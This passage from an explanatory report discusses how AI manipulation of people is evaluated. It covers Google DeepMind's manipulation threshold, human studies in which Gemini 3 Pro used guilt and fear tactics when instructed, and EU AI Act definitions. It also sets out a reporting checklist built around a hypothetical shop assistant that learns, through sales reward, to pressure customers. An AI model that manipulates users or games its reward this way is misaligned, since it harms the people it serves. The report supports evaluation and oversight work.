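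### Google DeepMind's threshold and human studies

Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company told Axios that its new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, keeps the threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

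If a model reaches the threshold, the company must argue in writing that its safeguards are adequate before it releases the model externally. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Like OpenAI's criteria, this recommendation gives less weight to gradual harm.

The company's nine human studies, by Akbulut and colleagues, are much better evidence for a claim about manipulating people than a test on another model. They also show why counting manipulative tactics is not enough to measure influence. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use tactics such as guilt and fear, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ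 significantly in how much they influenced people's views on policy. On investments, the version with explicit instructions did strengthen people's existing views more often.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often in these than with people. They think this was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A developer who tests with simulated users can therefore get the wrong rate of manipulative tactics, even without trying to measure whether the tactics work.

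The human studies have their own limits. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The model's success in one subject area didn't predict its success in another, and it was least effective on health. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a company can't assume that the result of a study in one country applies everywhere.

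A more important gap is that the threshold covers misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to manipulate others. An AI shop assistant that learns to pressure customers because pressure earns reward doesn't fit this well, since nobody may have intended it. The human studies don't address this case either, because the researchers gave the model its goal. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

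### The European Union's rules

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and the Act's voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm.

Such a definition makes sense for a ban because it doesn't cover ordinary advertising. It is awkward for testing before release, because researchers may not cause significant harm to find out whether a system would, and simulated customers can't be harmed. The word "likely" allows indirect evidence, but a company would have to combine a simulated finding with evidence of influence on real people and an argument about what real customers would lose.

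Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulative behaviour as well as its effects, because developers can observe behaviour before release. So far, the behaviour doesn't consistently predict the effects. If it did, developers could test for it cheaply and skip most human trials.

### What a report of a simulated finding should disclose

A reader can judge a simulated finding only if the researchers explain how they got it. A good report would include:

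- Which of the three claims the finding supports. "Can learn to manipulate users who reward it" is a different result from "manipulates users".
- How the researchers built the simulated users, including the language model, instructions and training data, and which weaknesses they put in deliberately. The report should also give the share of vulnerable users and what the AI system could know about them.
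- What the system earned reward for, and who or what judged the results.
- The exact measure of manipulation and the code for it, with results for at least one other reasonable measure. Winecoff and colleagues recommend that the field agree on a few core measures and that researchers report these even when they add their own. Researchers may have good reason to hold back messages that work on people, but not the code that scores them.
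- How many strategies, training runs and versions the researchers tried, and how they chose the one they describe.
- Whether training used shortcuts that exist only in a simulator. Vandergrift and colleagues mention learning from many parallel copies of the same environment, up to 1,024 in one method. This matters less for a chatbot that learns from thousands of users at once than for one that serves a single customer.
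- How the strategy did in stress tests, including the ones it failed.
- Any results from people, with the baseline, the transfer ratio, its margin of error and a description of who took part. If there are none, the summary should say so, not just the section on limitations.
- Known human weaknesses that the simulated users lack. Without this, a reader can't tell what a negative result rules out.

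For the online shop, the developer might write a short summary saying that an assistant rewarded for sales learned to repeat a phrase that raised sales to simulated customers from 10% to 90%. The phrase had no effect on a second simulator and raised sales to real customers by one percentage point. The simulated customers never got tired, so the test cannot rule out tactics that work on tired people late at night.
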